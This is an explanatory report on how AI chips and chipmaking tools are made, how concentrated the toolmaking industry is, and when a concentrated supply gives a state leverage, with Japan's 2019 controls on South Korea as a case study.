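# Chipmaking equipment, Singapore and leverage over AI development

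## How is an AI chip made, and with what tools?

Chipmaking equipment is the machinery used to deposit, pattern and etch materials, and to clean, inspect, package and test computer chips. The industry calls these machines tools, and factories called fabs use them to make chips on discs of silicon. Developers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems on AI chips, which are processors built to do enormous amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. The best-known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and even fewer can build the machines needed to make them. This dependence has led governments to intervene. The United States restricts sales of both tools and chips to China, and the rivalry between the two countries puts pressure on Singapore, where mostly foreign firms build about a fifth of the world's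 chipmaking equipment.

### From design to finished wafer

To design an AI chip, engineers decide what it has to do, draw its circuits, check them in simulation, and send a chip factory, or fab, the patterns for the chip's many layers. The designer and the fab often belong to different companies. *How microchips are made*, an introduction by the Dutch lithography machine maker ASML, lists Nvidia among the "fabless" firms, which design chips but own no factories. These firms pay a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make their chips. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips. The company whose name is on an AI chip may therefore never have bought a chipmaking tool, and its supply depends on the tools its foundry can buy.

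The fab starts with a wafer, a disc usually 300 mm across that a supplier has sliced from a bar of very pure silicon and polished. The wafer then goes through a repeated cycle of steps, which *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes. A deposition tool lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material over the wafer, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine then projects light onto the resist using a reticle, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and its optics shrink the pattern. With the most common type of resist, the areas the light hits become soluble and wash away. An etching tool uses gases or a chemical bath to remove the uncovered material, while the remaining resist protects the rest. On layers that hold transistors, the electronic switches that make up a chip, an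 implanter may fire ions (charged atoms) into the silicon to change how well it conducts.

Then the wafer needs cleaning, and often polishing to flatten it for the next film. Metrology and inspection tools measure the printed lines, check that each layer lines up with the one below, and find defects. Yole Group, a market research firm, counts all of these as wafer fab equipment, along with annealing tools, which heat the wafer, and bonding tools, which join wafers or chips.

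The wafer then goes through these steps again for the next layer. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, which ASML notes must line up with nanometre precision. Li writes that the whole process takes thousands of steps and ASML writes that it takes hundreds, presumably because they count different things as a step. Their estimates of the total time are closer, at more than three months and up to four months. Nearly every layer passes through nearly every class of machine, so a fab that cannot buy etchers cannot make chips, however many lithography machines it owns.

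### Why lithography sets the smallest feature

Lithography gets most of the attention all the same, because it decides how small the features on a chip can be. ASML gives the limit as a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot physically fall below 0.25. To print smaller features, engineers need a shorter wavelength, a higher NA or a lower k₁.

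The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm. With air between the lens and the wafer, NA cannot exceed 1. In 2003 ASML developed a way to project the light through a layer of water instead, which raised NA to as much as 1.35. This technique, immersion DUV, is close to the limit for 193 nm light. Fabs can still print finer patterns with it by exposing one layer several times (multiple patterning), but this takes more time and causes more errors, which matters a great deal for Chinese fabs.

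Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) instead shortens the wavelength to 13.5 nm. *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (Middleton, 2024) reports that ASML's first pre-production EUV machine, shipped in 2010, cut the smallest feature from more than 30 nm to 13 nm. High-NA EUV is a newer version with larger optics. The table compares the three, and its fourth column is calculated from each machine's wavelength and aperture, using the formula with k₁ at 0.25.

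| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Theoretical floor | Resolution ASML quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 36 nm | over 30 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 10 nm | 13 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | about 6 nm | 8 nm |

The shorter wavelength creates severe engineering problems. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including glass and air, so the machine works in a near-vacuum and uses mirrors where a DUV machine has lenses. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* describes how a powerful laser produces the light by firing at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each some 30 micrometres across. A weaker first pulse flattens each droplet, and the main pulse turns it into plasma, which gives off the light. ASML needed years to make the light bright enough. According to its *Our business strategy*, the 2010 prototype delivered one watt, and the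 source reached 250 watts only in 2018, which let chipmakers start volume production at 125 wafers an hour. ASML, which still has no competitor in EUV, puts its spending on EUV research at more than €6 billion over 17 years.

A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means denser chips, but it no longer matches the size of anything on the chip. Chipmakers use the standard EUV machine, which has a resolution of 13 nm, at all three of those nodes. ASML expects fabs to need both EUV and DUV for many years, using EUV for a chip's most intricate layers and DUV for the others. A company making the most advanced AI chips therefore also depends on the older DUV machines.

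### Yield

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A speck of dust in the wrong place can ruin a chip, so fabs keep their air about 10,000 times cleaner than outdoor air. Small errors in any tool do similar damage. Big chips are the most likely to fail because each one has more area where a defect can land. In the simplest textbook model, yield equals e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area.

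AI processors are among the largest chips made. A big one covers around 8 square centimetres, and a 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 60 of them. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the model gives a yield of 45 per cent, or 27 good chips. At 0.3 defects, it gives 9 per cent, or five or six chips. A phone chip of one square centimetre would still yield 74 per cent at that higher defect rate. Real results are better because designers build in spare circuits and sell chips with the faulty parts switched off. Even so, one fab can make several times as many AI chips as another with the same tools at the same node, so a count of machines alone is a poor guide to a country's chip output.

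### Memory, packaging and test

A processor can only work as fast as data reaches it, so an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips joined by vertical electrical connections. Memory makers produce the individual chips in their own fabs, using the same cycle of deposition, lithography and etching. They are large buyers of tools, accounting for 46 per cent of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

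The next stage is assembly, testing and packaging. Chua, Chua and Lim's *Analysing Singapore's Semiconductor Industry Using Supply, Use and Input-Output Tables* lists its main operations as dicing (sawing up the wafer), mounting (fixing each piece to a small baseboard), electrical bonding (wiring it up), encapsulation (sealing it) and testing. For an AI chip, the packager also sets the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring, close enough together for data to pass between them quickly. One faulty memory stack can ruin the whole expensive package, so manufacturers test the parts before joining them and test the finished package afterwards. Server makers then mount the packages on circuit boards, and data centre operators link the servers into clusters.

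### Tools need their makers for years

A fab still depends on the maker of a lithography machine after buying it. ASML employs around 10,000 customer support staff, provides support round the clock, and says it meets more than 99 per cent of requests for parts within 24 hours. It says a stopped machine can cost thousands of euros a minute. Some parts wear out. Tin dirties the mirror that collects light inside an EUV source, and the trade magazine Bits&Chips reports that sources run for well over a year before the mirror needs replacing. Software does some of the monitoring and fault-finding, but ASML says its newer and more complex systems, especially EUV, still rely heavily on human experts.

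ASML's accounts support its claim that its service is indispensable, though it has an obvious interest in making that claim. In the third quarter of 2026, machines already in the field brought in €3.29 billion of its €11.66 billion in revenue, or 28 per cent. That figure includes upgrades as well as repairs, since ASML (2025) defines it as service plus "field option" sales. The share is higher at Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition tools, which reported $2.47 billion of its $6.72 billion in quarterly revenue under customer support, a heading that also includes some older-generation equipment (Lam Research, 2026).

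TrendForce, a market research firm, expects a fab's yield and output to fall over time without the original supplier's maintenance. It adds that the fab can stockpile spare parts or hire outside engineers, but that these engineers may struggle with precision components and proprietary software. McGuire (2025) told the US House Foreign Affairs Committee that components and servicing from allied countries help China keep its advanced foreign tools working. A government can therefore put pressure on a fab by restricting support for machines the fab already owns.

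### What a state can withhold, and how soon it hurts

The argument that chipmaking equipment gives power over AI has three steps. Tools limit how many advanced chips the world's fabs can make, chip output limits compute (the computing power available to train or run AI systems), and compute limits what AI developers can do. The first step has good evidence at present, since ASML expects demand for its lithography machines to exceed what it can build in both 2027 and 2028. On the third, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the performance of general-purpose models improves predictably as developers apply more compute. They also concede that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, and that some specialised systems do impressive things with far less compute.

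Sastry and colleagues also explain why governments restrict hardware rather than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but chips and the tools that make them are physical objects that a seller can refuse to hand over. A government can also restrict remote access, the use of chips in a data centre abroad over the network without importing them.

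These three controls take effect at very different speeds. The intervals below are estimates from how production works, and stockpiles can stretch them.

- **Remote access:** the customer feels the loss the same day. A cloud provider closes the account and the computing stops, although the customer keeps any data and models it has stored elsewhere.
- **Finished chips:** a developer keeps the chips it already has, and they can run for years. The shortage shows when it wants a bigger cluster or when rivals move to a new generation, which could be within months for a company with a large order outstanding.
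- **Tools:** an AI developer feels a ban on new machines last. The fab's existing lines carry on, and what goes missing is the capacity it would have added. New machines take months to install and tune, and each wafer then spends months in production, so the gap in AI chips probably opens after a year or more. A halt to parts and servicing works faster, as the fab's spares run out.

Measures that take effect quickly tend to be easier to get around. A customer shut out by one cloud provider can look for another, and a buyer whom Nvidia turns away can try a reseller in a third country. But a fab that loses its supply of EUV machines has no other manufacturer to buy them from.

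## When does a concentrated supply become a chokepoint?

ASML has no competitor in EUV machines, but that alone doesn't give any government power over the fabs that buy them. A government also needs the legal means to stop a sale, and the buyer must have no quick way around the ban. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of this kind of power.

### How hubs form and who can use them

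Farrell and Newman describe much of the world economy as networks of nodes, such as banks, companies or computers, and the ties between them. In many networks a few nodes, the hubs, have far more ties than the rest. This happens partly because a newcomer is slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many connections, which over time makes the network very unequal. Many services also become more useful as more people use them, so users converge on the largest. Hubs also learn more than other nodes because they deal with more partners, which gives others another reason to deal with them. Hubs can form without anyone planning them, as companies look for lower costs and bigger market shares, and a government later discovers that much of the world's traffic runs through its territory.

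Once a hub exists, a challenger must offer a better service and persuade many users to switch at once. Most hubs are in rich industrial countries, especially the United States, which led innovation during the latest wave of globalization.

Farrell and Newman identify two ways for a state to use a hub. It can collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can watch everyone else. It can also limit or punish other people's use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

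Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, ordered SWIFT to stop serving sanctioned Iranian banks. Iran's major banks, including its central bank, lost access to the international payment system, and restoring it became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear talks.

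Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub in this way only if it has physical or legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to exercise that authority. SWIFT is based near Brussels, but the EU has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and acted against Iran only when its member states agreed unanimously. When the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and threatened SWIFT with sanctions, SWIFT again cut off key Iranian banks, despite the EU's objections.

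The internet shows the opposite gap. American agencies could legally compel technology companies to hand over data on foreigners, and they did so on a large scale. But the government did not cut other countries off, because it lacked institutions that could order the companies to do so and successive administrations believed that an open internet served American interests.

Chipmaking tools fit this account only partly. Farrell and Newman studied finance and the internet, and mention supply chains only in passing. A bank gains when another bank joins SWIFT, but a fab gains much less when a rival buys the same lithography machine. A toolmaker's position probably owes more to accumulated know-how and enormous development costs. Farrell and Newman also distinguish network power from bilateral dependence, in which one country relies on another for a good that has no other supplier. Tools have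 features of both, since each sale is a deal between one buyer and one seller, yet a fab that loses access to EUV machines cannot buy them from another country. A state might also get a weak version of the panopticon effect, because toolmakers' engineers work inside customers' fabs and learn something about what happens there.

### What the critics dispute

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, the introduction to a book of responses to the theory, accepts that this power exists but doubts how common and how useful it is. He complains that commentators now call almost anything "weaponized". More importantly, he argues that a state that controls a hub will attempt coercion more often, because it can act without many allies and with little harm to itself, but he sees no reason to think the attempts succeed more often. The first Trump administration's financial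 sanctions on Iran and Venezuela won no concessions, although the threat of penalties on foreign firms did work against European allies. The same administration nearly bankrupted the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE without intending to.

He adds that many attempts fail because the targets see them coming and prepare, and that a state that overuses a hub risks losing its central position. But he thinks countries find it much harder to leave a network than to end a dependence on one partner. Russian, Chinese and European efforts to move away from the dollar had achieved little when he wrote.

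Farrell and Newman had already conceded some of this in 2019, when they wrote that the theory does not apply to markets such as oil, which has too many sellers for any single point of control, and that targets would look for ways to escape such control. They extend and refine the argument in the last chapter of Drezner's book, in reply to the other contributors. *The Weaponized World Economy*, their 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, shifts the emphasis to retaliation, as others now use the same methods against the United States. China's controls on minerals are the obvious case.

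### A test with four conditions

These arguments suggest a test for any concentrated supply. It is a chokepoint that a state can use if all four of these conditions hold:

1. There are few suppliers, so the buyer cannot simply place the order elsewhere.
2. Substitution time is long, so the buyer will need years to find or build a replacement.
3. A state has legal power over the supplier, along with officials able to enforce an order.
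4. The state can bear the cost, including lost sales, retaliation and quarrels with allies.

The number of suppliers and the substitution time are separate conditions because a monopoly can be easy to break. One factory may make the world's entire supply of a chemical only because nobody else has bothered to make it. The condition on legal power combines Farrell and Newman's points about authority and institutions. If the suppliers are in several countries, the governments of those countries have to act together, unless one of them can apply its own law to foreign companies, as the United States tries to do with its export rules.

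Cost helps explain why the United States kept the internet open, although it is not one of Farrell and Newman's formal conditions. It differs from the other three because a government can choose to accept a higher cost. The same ban may be too expensive in an ordinary trade dispute but acceptable if the government expects a war.

### A toy example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why substitution time matters so much. Suppose a state cuts off a buyer, and we add up each side's losses over the next 60 months. The buyer loses 50 units a month until it has a substitute. The supplier loses 10 units a month in sales for all 60 months, because the buyer does not come back after finding a replacement.

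The buyer's total loss is 50 times the substitution time in months. The supplier's loss is always 10 × 60 = 600.

| Substitution time | Buyer's loss | Supplier's loss | Buyer's loss per unit lost by the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 300 | 600 | 0.5 |
| 12 months | 600 | 600 | 1 |
| 24 months | 1,200 | 600 | 2 |
| 60 months | 3,000 | 600 | 5 |

With a 60-month substitution time, the buyer loses five times as much from the ban as the supplier. With a 12-month substitution time, both lose 600 in total, although the buyer still loses five times as much per month. The first month's losses are the same in every row, so they don't show this difference.

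The buyer's monthly loss is larger than the supplier's because a missing input stops everything the buyer makes with it. A fab without a particular gas loses the value of the chips it can't make, which is far more than the price of the gas. Stockpiles reduce the buyer's loss but not the supplier's. If the buyer has six months of stock and needs 12 months to find a substitute, it loses 300 and the supplier still loses 600.

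The model leaves out changes in losses from month to month. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a state may let its own companies lose 600 to impose a loss of 300 on a military rival, or for losses after month 60, when the supplier may still be losing sales to a competitor that the ban helped create.

### Threats, bans and wear

A threat that works costs the supplier nothing, because sales continue, but it also warns the buyer, which can weaken a later ban. Suppose the buyer in the toy example responds to a threat by starting a 60-month project to replace the supplier, and the ban comes 48 months later. The buyer then has only 12 months left to wait and loses 600 instead of 3,000, not counting the cost of the project. The supplier still loses 600 over the 60 months after the ban.

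Farrell and Newman describe cases of governments pushing back against chokepoints or looking for ways around them. When Western governments discussed cutting Russia off from SWIFT after the Ukraine crisis of 2014, Russian leaders responded with threats of their own, and President Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". The American decision to cut ZTE off from its suppliers seems to have made the Chinese government reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. After the United States left the Iran deal, Germany's foreign minister raised the idea of European payment channels beyond American reach. Farrell and Newman expect the greatest damage if allies defect, since allies control many of the other important hubs or could build alternatives. The same concern applies to chipmaking, where the leading toolmakers are American, Dutch and Japanese.

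How long a chokepoint lasts depends on how hard it is to replace. Drezner suggests that technologies with massive fixed costs are generally less vulnerable to disruption, which favours the makers of advanced lithography machines. A state that knows its advantage will last can use it more than once.

Carrying out a threat also changes what a state can offer in a negotiation. Before a ban, it can offer not to impose one. Afterwards, it can only offer to resume supply, which loses its value once the buyer has a substitute. In 2015, three years after losing access to SWIFT, Iran still badly wanted it back because nothing comparable had replaced it. So a state that wants a concession has to get it before the substitute is ready. A state that only wants to deny the buyer something needs no concession, because it gains from the delay.

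### Japan's restrictions on South Korea in 2019

Japan's controls on chip chemicals are a good case for the test because economists have measured what happened next. On July 1, 2019, the Japanese government announced restrictions on exports of three materials to South Korea. The restrictions took effect on July 4 and covered photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (used to etch and clean wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (used in smartphone displays).

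Japan restricted the sales without banning them. Exporters could no longer use bulk licences, which cover many shipments, and had to apply for individual ones, according to *Additional restrictions added to METI's licensing policies and procedures on exports* (2019), a client note from the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rule also covered related technology. Wccftech's *Japan Stalls Vital Chemical Exports To South Korean Chipmakers* reported a 90-day wait for approval.

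The official reason was that Japan's trade ministry had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of materials with possible military uses. News media mostly saw the move as retaliation for a 2018 ruling in which South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labour.

Japan's position looked strong because it could threaten South Korea's large chip trade by holding up a small trade in materials. According to The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan's wartime history*, Japan made about 90 per cent of the world's fluorinated polyimide and photoresist and about 70 per cent of its etching gas. South Korea bought 94 per cent of its fluorinated polyimide, 92 per cent of its photoresist and 44 per cent of its etching gas from Japan. These purchases came to only $144 million in the first five months of 2019, while chips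 made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports.

Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, used trade data up to May 2021 to estimate the effects. They compared Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of the same materials to other countries and its exports of similar products. To check whether chance could explain the results, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times with products or destinations that the controls did not affect.

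The results differed by material:

| Material | Japan's exports to South Korea | What South Korea did |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Down 96.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2019 and still low in 2021 | Bought more from the United States and Taiwan and made more at home |
| Photoresist | No clear fall | Bought high-priced resist from Belgium |
| Fluorinated polyimide | No clear change | No clear change |

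A simple explanation for the missing effects is that the rules covered only part of each customs category. For photoresist, they mainly covered the type used in EUV lithography, which made up less than 1 per cent of the category by quantity, so the trade statistics could easily hide a shortage of it. Japan also relaxed its photoresist rules within six months, again allowing bulk licences for three years' supply (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*).

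Hydrogen fluoride is the clearest case, and South Korea coped. Its total imports of the chemical barely changed relative to other products, even though supplies from Japan had almost stopped. Purchases from the United States and Taiwan jumped, although Makioka and Zhang found signs that these were already changing before July 2019. Japan's share of South Korea's etching gas imports had fallen from 72.2 per cent in 2010 to 43.9 per cent in early 2019, according to Wccftech's *Semiconductor Raw Material Import Critical For South Korean Industry*.

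In August 2019 the South Korean government also named 100 strategic products, including the three restricted materials, and promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to develop production at home. On January 2, 2020, six months after the controls began, it announced that the chemical company Soulbrain could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride of the purity that chipmakers need. Samsung began using the Korean product in part of its manufacturing.

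The photoresist result shows a gap in Japan's legal power. In the third quarter of 2019, the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose by an estimated 947.5 per cent, mostly because the price per kilogram went up, which suggests a switch to the expensive EUV type. The press reported that Samsung was buying it from a joint venture between IMEC, a Belgian research centre, and JSR, a Japanese chemical company. So JSR was helping to supply a substitute for the exports its own government had restricted, from a plant outside Japan.

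The controls seem to have hurt Japanese suppliers. The combined sales of four parent companies that Makioka and Zhang followed fell by 2.6 per cent in 2019, 2.3 per cent in 2020 and 10.3 per cent in 2021. Sales at the same companies' South Korean subsidiaries were 55.7 per cent higher in 2019–2021 than in the three years before. Four South Korean competitors also grew and greatly increased their investment. These figures are only suggestive, because they cover few companies and a period that overlapped with the pandemic. But they fit a warning from suppliers and experts that Japan could lose its dominance of the market, which the Taipei Times (2019) reported a month after the controls began.

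There is less evidence of serious damage to South Korea's chipmakers, although Dumas (2021), in *Japan-South Korea's Rivalry*, wrote that the restrictions put the electronics industry "in disarray". Makioka and Zhang found that South Korea's imports of chipmaking tools from the Netherlands and Germany almost vanished in the third quarter of 2019, and they suggest that chipmakers put off buying machines because they feared running out of chemicals. But one quarter can mislead because tool sales consist of a few very expensive deliveries, and the memory market was already in a slump. South Korea's chip exports also dipped in late 2019, but Makioka and Zhang call that result inconclusive.

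By the four-condition test, Japan had few rivals, at least in the purest grades, a trade ministry that could enforce its rules, and a small cost to the state. But the substitution time was not long, and Japan's legal power did not cover the whole supply of photoresist. The outcome for hydrogen fluoride resembles the short rows of the toy example: the buyer recovered within months, while the supplier's lost sales had still not returned almost two years later. Japan's official explanation also left it unclear what South Korea would have to do about the court ruling, and Drezner notes that sanctions work better when the demands are clear.

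A fab uses up hydrogen fluoride every day, and several companies already knew how to make it. Soulbrain had to raise the purity of a product it understood, whereas ASML spent 17 years on EUV research. South Korea's quick recovery is therefore a poor guide to how soon a country could replace a lithography machine. It is a better guide to how soon a country could replace the gases, resists and simpler parts that a fab buys repeatedly.

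## Where are the tools and the advanced factories concentrated?

South Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride within months because several other companies already knew how to make it. A fab has much less choice when it buys machines. In 2024 five companies (ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA) took 76 per cent of the revenue of the world's twenty largest toolmakers. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) reprints the ranking behind that figure. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in stressing Taiwan's importance, but most of his numbers come from market research firms such as TrendForce.

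### Lithography and the companies behind it

ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 names Japan's Canon and Nikon as the company's main competitors in DUV machines. ASML has no competitors in EUV. Both rivals are far smaller in chip equipment. In the 2024 ranking of chip equipment sales, ASML had about ¥4.6 trillion and Canon had ¥281 billion. Nikon was outside the top twenty, where the last company had ¥132 billion. Canon sells simpler machines, so Nikon is the only established alternative to ASML for immersion DUV.

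The number of machines sold is a poor measure of this market. ASML sold 300 new lithography machines in 2025, down from 380 in 2024, yet its total sales rose from €28.3 billion to €32.7 billion. The growth came mainly from EUV machines, which cost far more than the others, and from servicing and upgrades.

ASML designs and assembles its machines but buys about 80 per cent of the materials and parts by cost. About 900 companies supply them, and for many parts, especially in EUV machines, there is only one supplier. The most important is Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company that makes all of ASML's lenses and mirrors. ASML says Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines it can build, and that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long. ASML makes the EUV light source itself, in San Diego, having bought the American company Cymer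 in 2013. The laser in the light source, which fires at tin droplets, comes from another German company, Trumpf.

An EUV machine also needs a photoresist that reacts to EUV light, and Japanese companies have a near-monopoly on it. A fab in Taiwan that prints a layer with EUV therefore uses a Dutch machine with German mirrors, an American-made light source and Japanese chemicals.

### Deposition, etching, inspection and test

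The other large toolmakers are mostly American or Japanese. The table shows each company's share of the top twenty's 2024 revenue and its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, both from Tung.

| Company | Headquarters | Main tools | Share, 2024 | Revenue, Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography | 23.2% | $8.8 billion |
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition, etching, polishing | 20.3% | $6.8 billion |
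| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition | 12.3% | $5.3 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Resist coating, etching, deposition | 11.7% | $4.3 billion |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and metrology | 8.3% | $3.2 billion |
| Advantest | Japan | Test | 3.4% | $1.8 billion |
| Naura | China | Etching, deposition | 2.5% | $1.6 billion |

A fab can usually buy the type of deposition or etching tool it needs from more than one company. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron compete in both markets, and the Dutch company ASM International competes in some kinds of deposition. But two of the three largest are American, and Tung writes that American firms lead in most categories of tool apart from lithography and wafer handling. KLA is well ahead in inspection, although Applied Materials and ASML sell competing products.

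Small companies can matter as much as large ones. Lasertec, a Japanese firm with 1.2 per cent of the top twenty's revenue, was for years the only company selling machines that use EUV light to inspect EUV reticles. A fab without one has to check its most expensive reticles for defects with less sensitive methods.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index (or Herfindahl–Hirschman index). To calculate it, they take each seller's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

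H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A market with one seller scores 100² = 10,000, one with four equal sellers scores 4 × 25² = 2,500, and one with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. Squaring makes large sellers count for much more than small ones. A company with 50 per cent of the market adds 2,500 points, while one with 1 per cent adds 1 point. The American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classed markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

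The 2024 ranking allows a rough calculation of the concentration index for two tool markets. In lithography, ASML and Canon had sales of ¥4,607 billion and ¥281 billion, or 94.2 and 5.8 per cent of their combined total, which gives an index of 94.2² + 5.8², or about 8,900. Including Nikon, at the highest sales it could have had while remaining outside the top twenty, lowers this to about 8,460. Both lithography figures are somewhat too high because ASML's sales include inspection tools and software. In test equipment, Advantest had 68 per cent and its American rival Teradyne 32 per cent of the two companies' combined sales, which gives 68² + 32², or about 5,650. Including smaller tester makers would lower this slightly.

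| Market | Index |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 10,000 |
| All lithography, 2024 | about 8,500 to 8,900 |
| Chip testers, 2024 | up to about 5,650 |
| All tools, top twenty makers, 2024 | about 1,360 |

A fab cannot print a pattern with an etching machine, so a buyer faces the concentration within each type of tool. The concentration index for all tools together is below the antitrust threshold, which makes the industry look more competitive than it is for buyers.

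The index can also treat countries as the sellers, which is more relevant to a government that wants to withhold tools. Grouping the same twenty companies by headquarters country gives an index of about 3,200. If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan acted together, they would count as one seller with a 94.5 per cent share, and the index would be about 8,900. The gap is one indication of how much a ban on tools depends on agreement among the three governments.

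The index leaves out substitution time, so a monopoly that others could soon break scores the same 10,000 as ASML's in EUV.

### Headquarters, assembly and use

A country's share of the tool industry depends heavily on whether one counts by where toolmakers are headquartered or by where customers bought the tools. The table compares the two. The purchase figures come from SEAJ (2026), the Japanese toolmakers' association, which compiles them with the trade body SEMI.

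| Country or region | Headquarters: share of top twenty's revenue, 2024 | Use: share of tool purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43.3% | 8.1% (North America) |
| Netherlands | 25.7% | 2.1% (all of Europe) |
| Japan | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| China | 3.5% | 36.5% |
| South Korea | 1.4% | 19.1% |
| Singapore | 0.7% | within the 3.9% for the rest of the world |
| Taiwan | no company in the top twenty | 23.3% |

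The figure for Japan differs from Tung's 20.8 per cent because his total omits Advantest and Screen, which his own list places in Japan. The list also counts SEMS as Japanese. This is presumably SEMES, Samsung's South Korean toolmaking subsidiary, so the table counts it under South Korea.

The two columns are not strictly comparable. The twenty companies' revenue in 2024 was ¥19.8 trillion, or more than $130 billion, while SEMI (2026) put worldwide tool purchases that year at $117 billion. Company revenue includes servicing and spare parts, and probably some other business, that SEMI does not count. These differences are too small to explain the contrast between countries. American companies' share of tool sales is about five times North American fabs' share of purchases, while Chinese fabs' share of purchases is more than ten times Chinese companies' share of sales.

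Tools can also be counted by where they are assembled, but this third count has the least data, since toolmakers report sales by the customer's location and rarely by the factory's. Singapore has the clearest figure, at about a fifth of world equipment output, even though its only company in the top twenty, the packaging toolmaker ASMPT, has 0.7 per cent of the revenue. ASML builds and tests modules and complete machines in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, so one of its machines may have crossed several borders before it reaches a customer.

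A government can give orders to companies headquartered on its territory and block exports of goods assembled there. Where the tools are used determines whom a ban would hurt and whose business the toolmakers would lose. Customers in China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, down from 36.1 per cent in 2024, while Taiwan accounted for 25.5 per cent and South Korea for 25.0 per cent. Together the three bought almost 80 per cent of what ASML sold, about the same as their share of all tools.

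Large equipment purchases do not mean that a country makes advanced chips. SEMI attributes China's $49.3 billion of spending in 2025 mostly to older nodes, with some advanced capacity. Any country's total also includes spending on foreign companies' fabs, such as TSMC's two fabs in China.

### Why so few toolmakers remain

ASML spent €2.0 billion on research and development in 2019 and €4.7 billion in 2025. A rival would have to fund similar spending without ASML's sales. In 2024 ASML's research budget was about two and a half times the entire revenue of Canon's chip equipment business. A company also has few machines over which to spread the cost. ASML sold 327 new and used lithography machines in 2025, so its research cost roughly €14 million per machine, ignoring its inspection tools. A competitor with the same budget that sold a third as many machines would have to recover more than €40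 million on each.

A newcomer would need more than money to make EUV machines. ASML says engineers with the expertise it needs are scarce and usually can't be hired from other industries, so it trains them itself. Nikon built an experimental EUV machine in the 2000s but never brought one into volume production. A newcomer would also have to find someone to make the mirrors, since ASML describes its arrangement with Zeiss as exclusive.

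Chipmakers help to develop the tools, which favours toolmakers that already have customers. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and helped to pay for its research. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had run over 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines, which ASML expects to begin supporting volume production only in 2027. The next version of the machine corrects faults that engineers find in these trials. Makers of etching and deposition tools similarly tune their machines with a chipmaker before a new node enters production. Once a fab has a process that gives a good yield, it has little reason to risk that yield by changing suppliers.

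There are also few buyers. ASML's two largest customers accounted for 38 per cent of its sales in 2025. A chipmaker might want a second supplier to bargain with, but it would have to buy worse machines for years to keep that supplier in business.

### Fabs, memory and packaging

American companies design most of the world's AI chips. According to Tung, Nvidia alone earned 57 per cent of the combined revenue of the ten largest fabless companies in 2025. Manufacturing is at least as concentrated, but it is centred in Taiwan. TSMC had 72.3 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 60.1 per cent three years earlier. Samsung came second with 6.5 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.1 per cent. The Herfindahl index for foundries is about 5,330, and TSMC's share accounts for almost all of it.

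Those shares cover only chips that foundries make for other companies, which leaves out most of Intel's production. TrendForce estimates that at the end of 2025, TSMC had 69 per cent of the three companies' combined capacity at 16 nm and finer, Samsung had 21 per cent and Intel had 10 per cent. That range includes nodes a decade old. TSMC has had almost no competition at 3 nm, which AI chips are now moving to. Samsung began mass production at 2 nm in December 2025, and in early 2026 Intel showcased its first processor made with 18A, its most advanced process. Tung thinks TSMC is still ahead of both.

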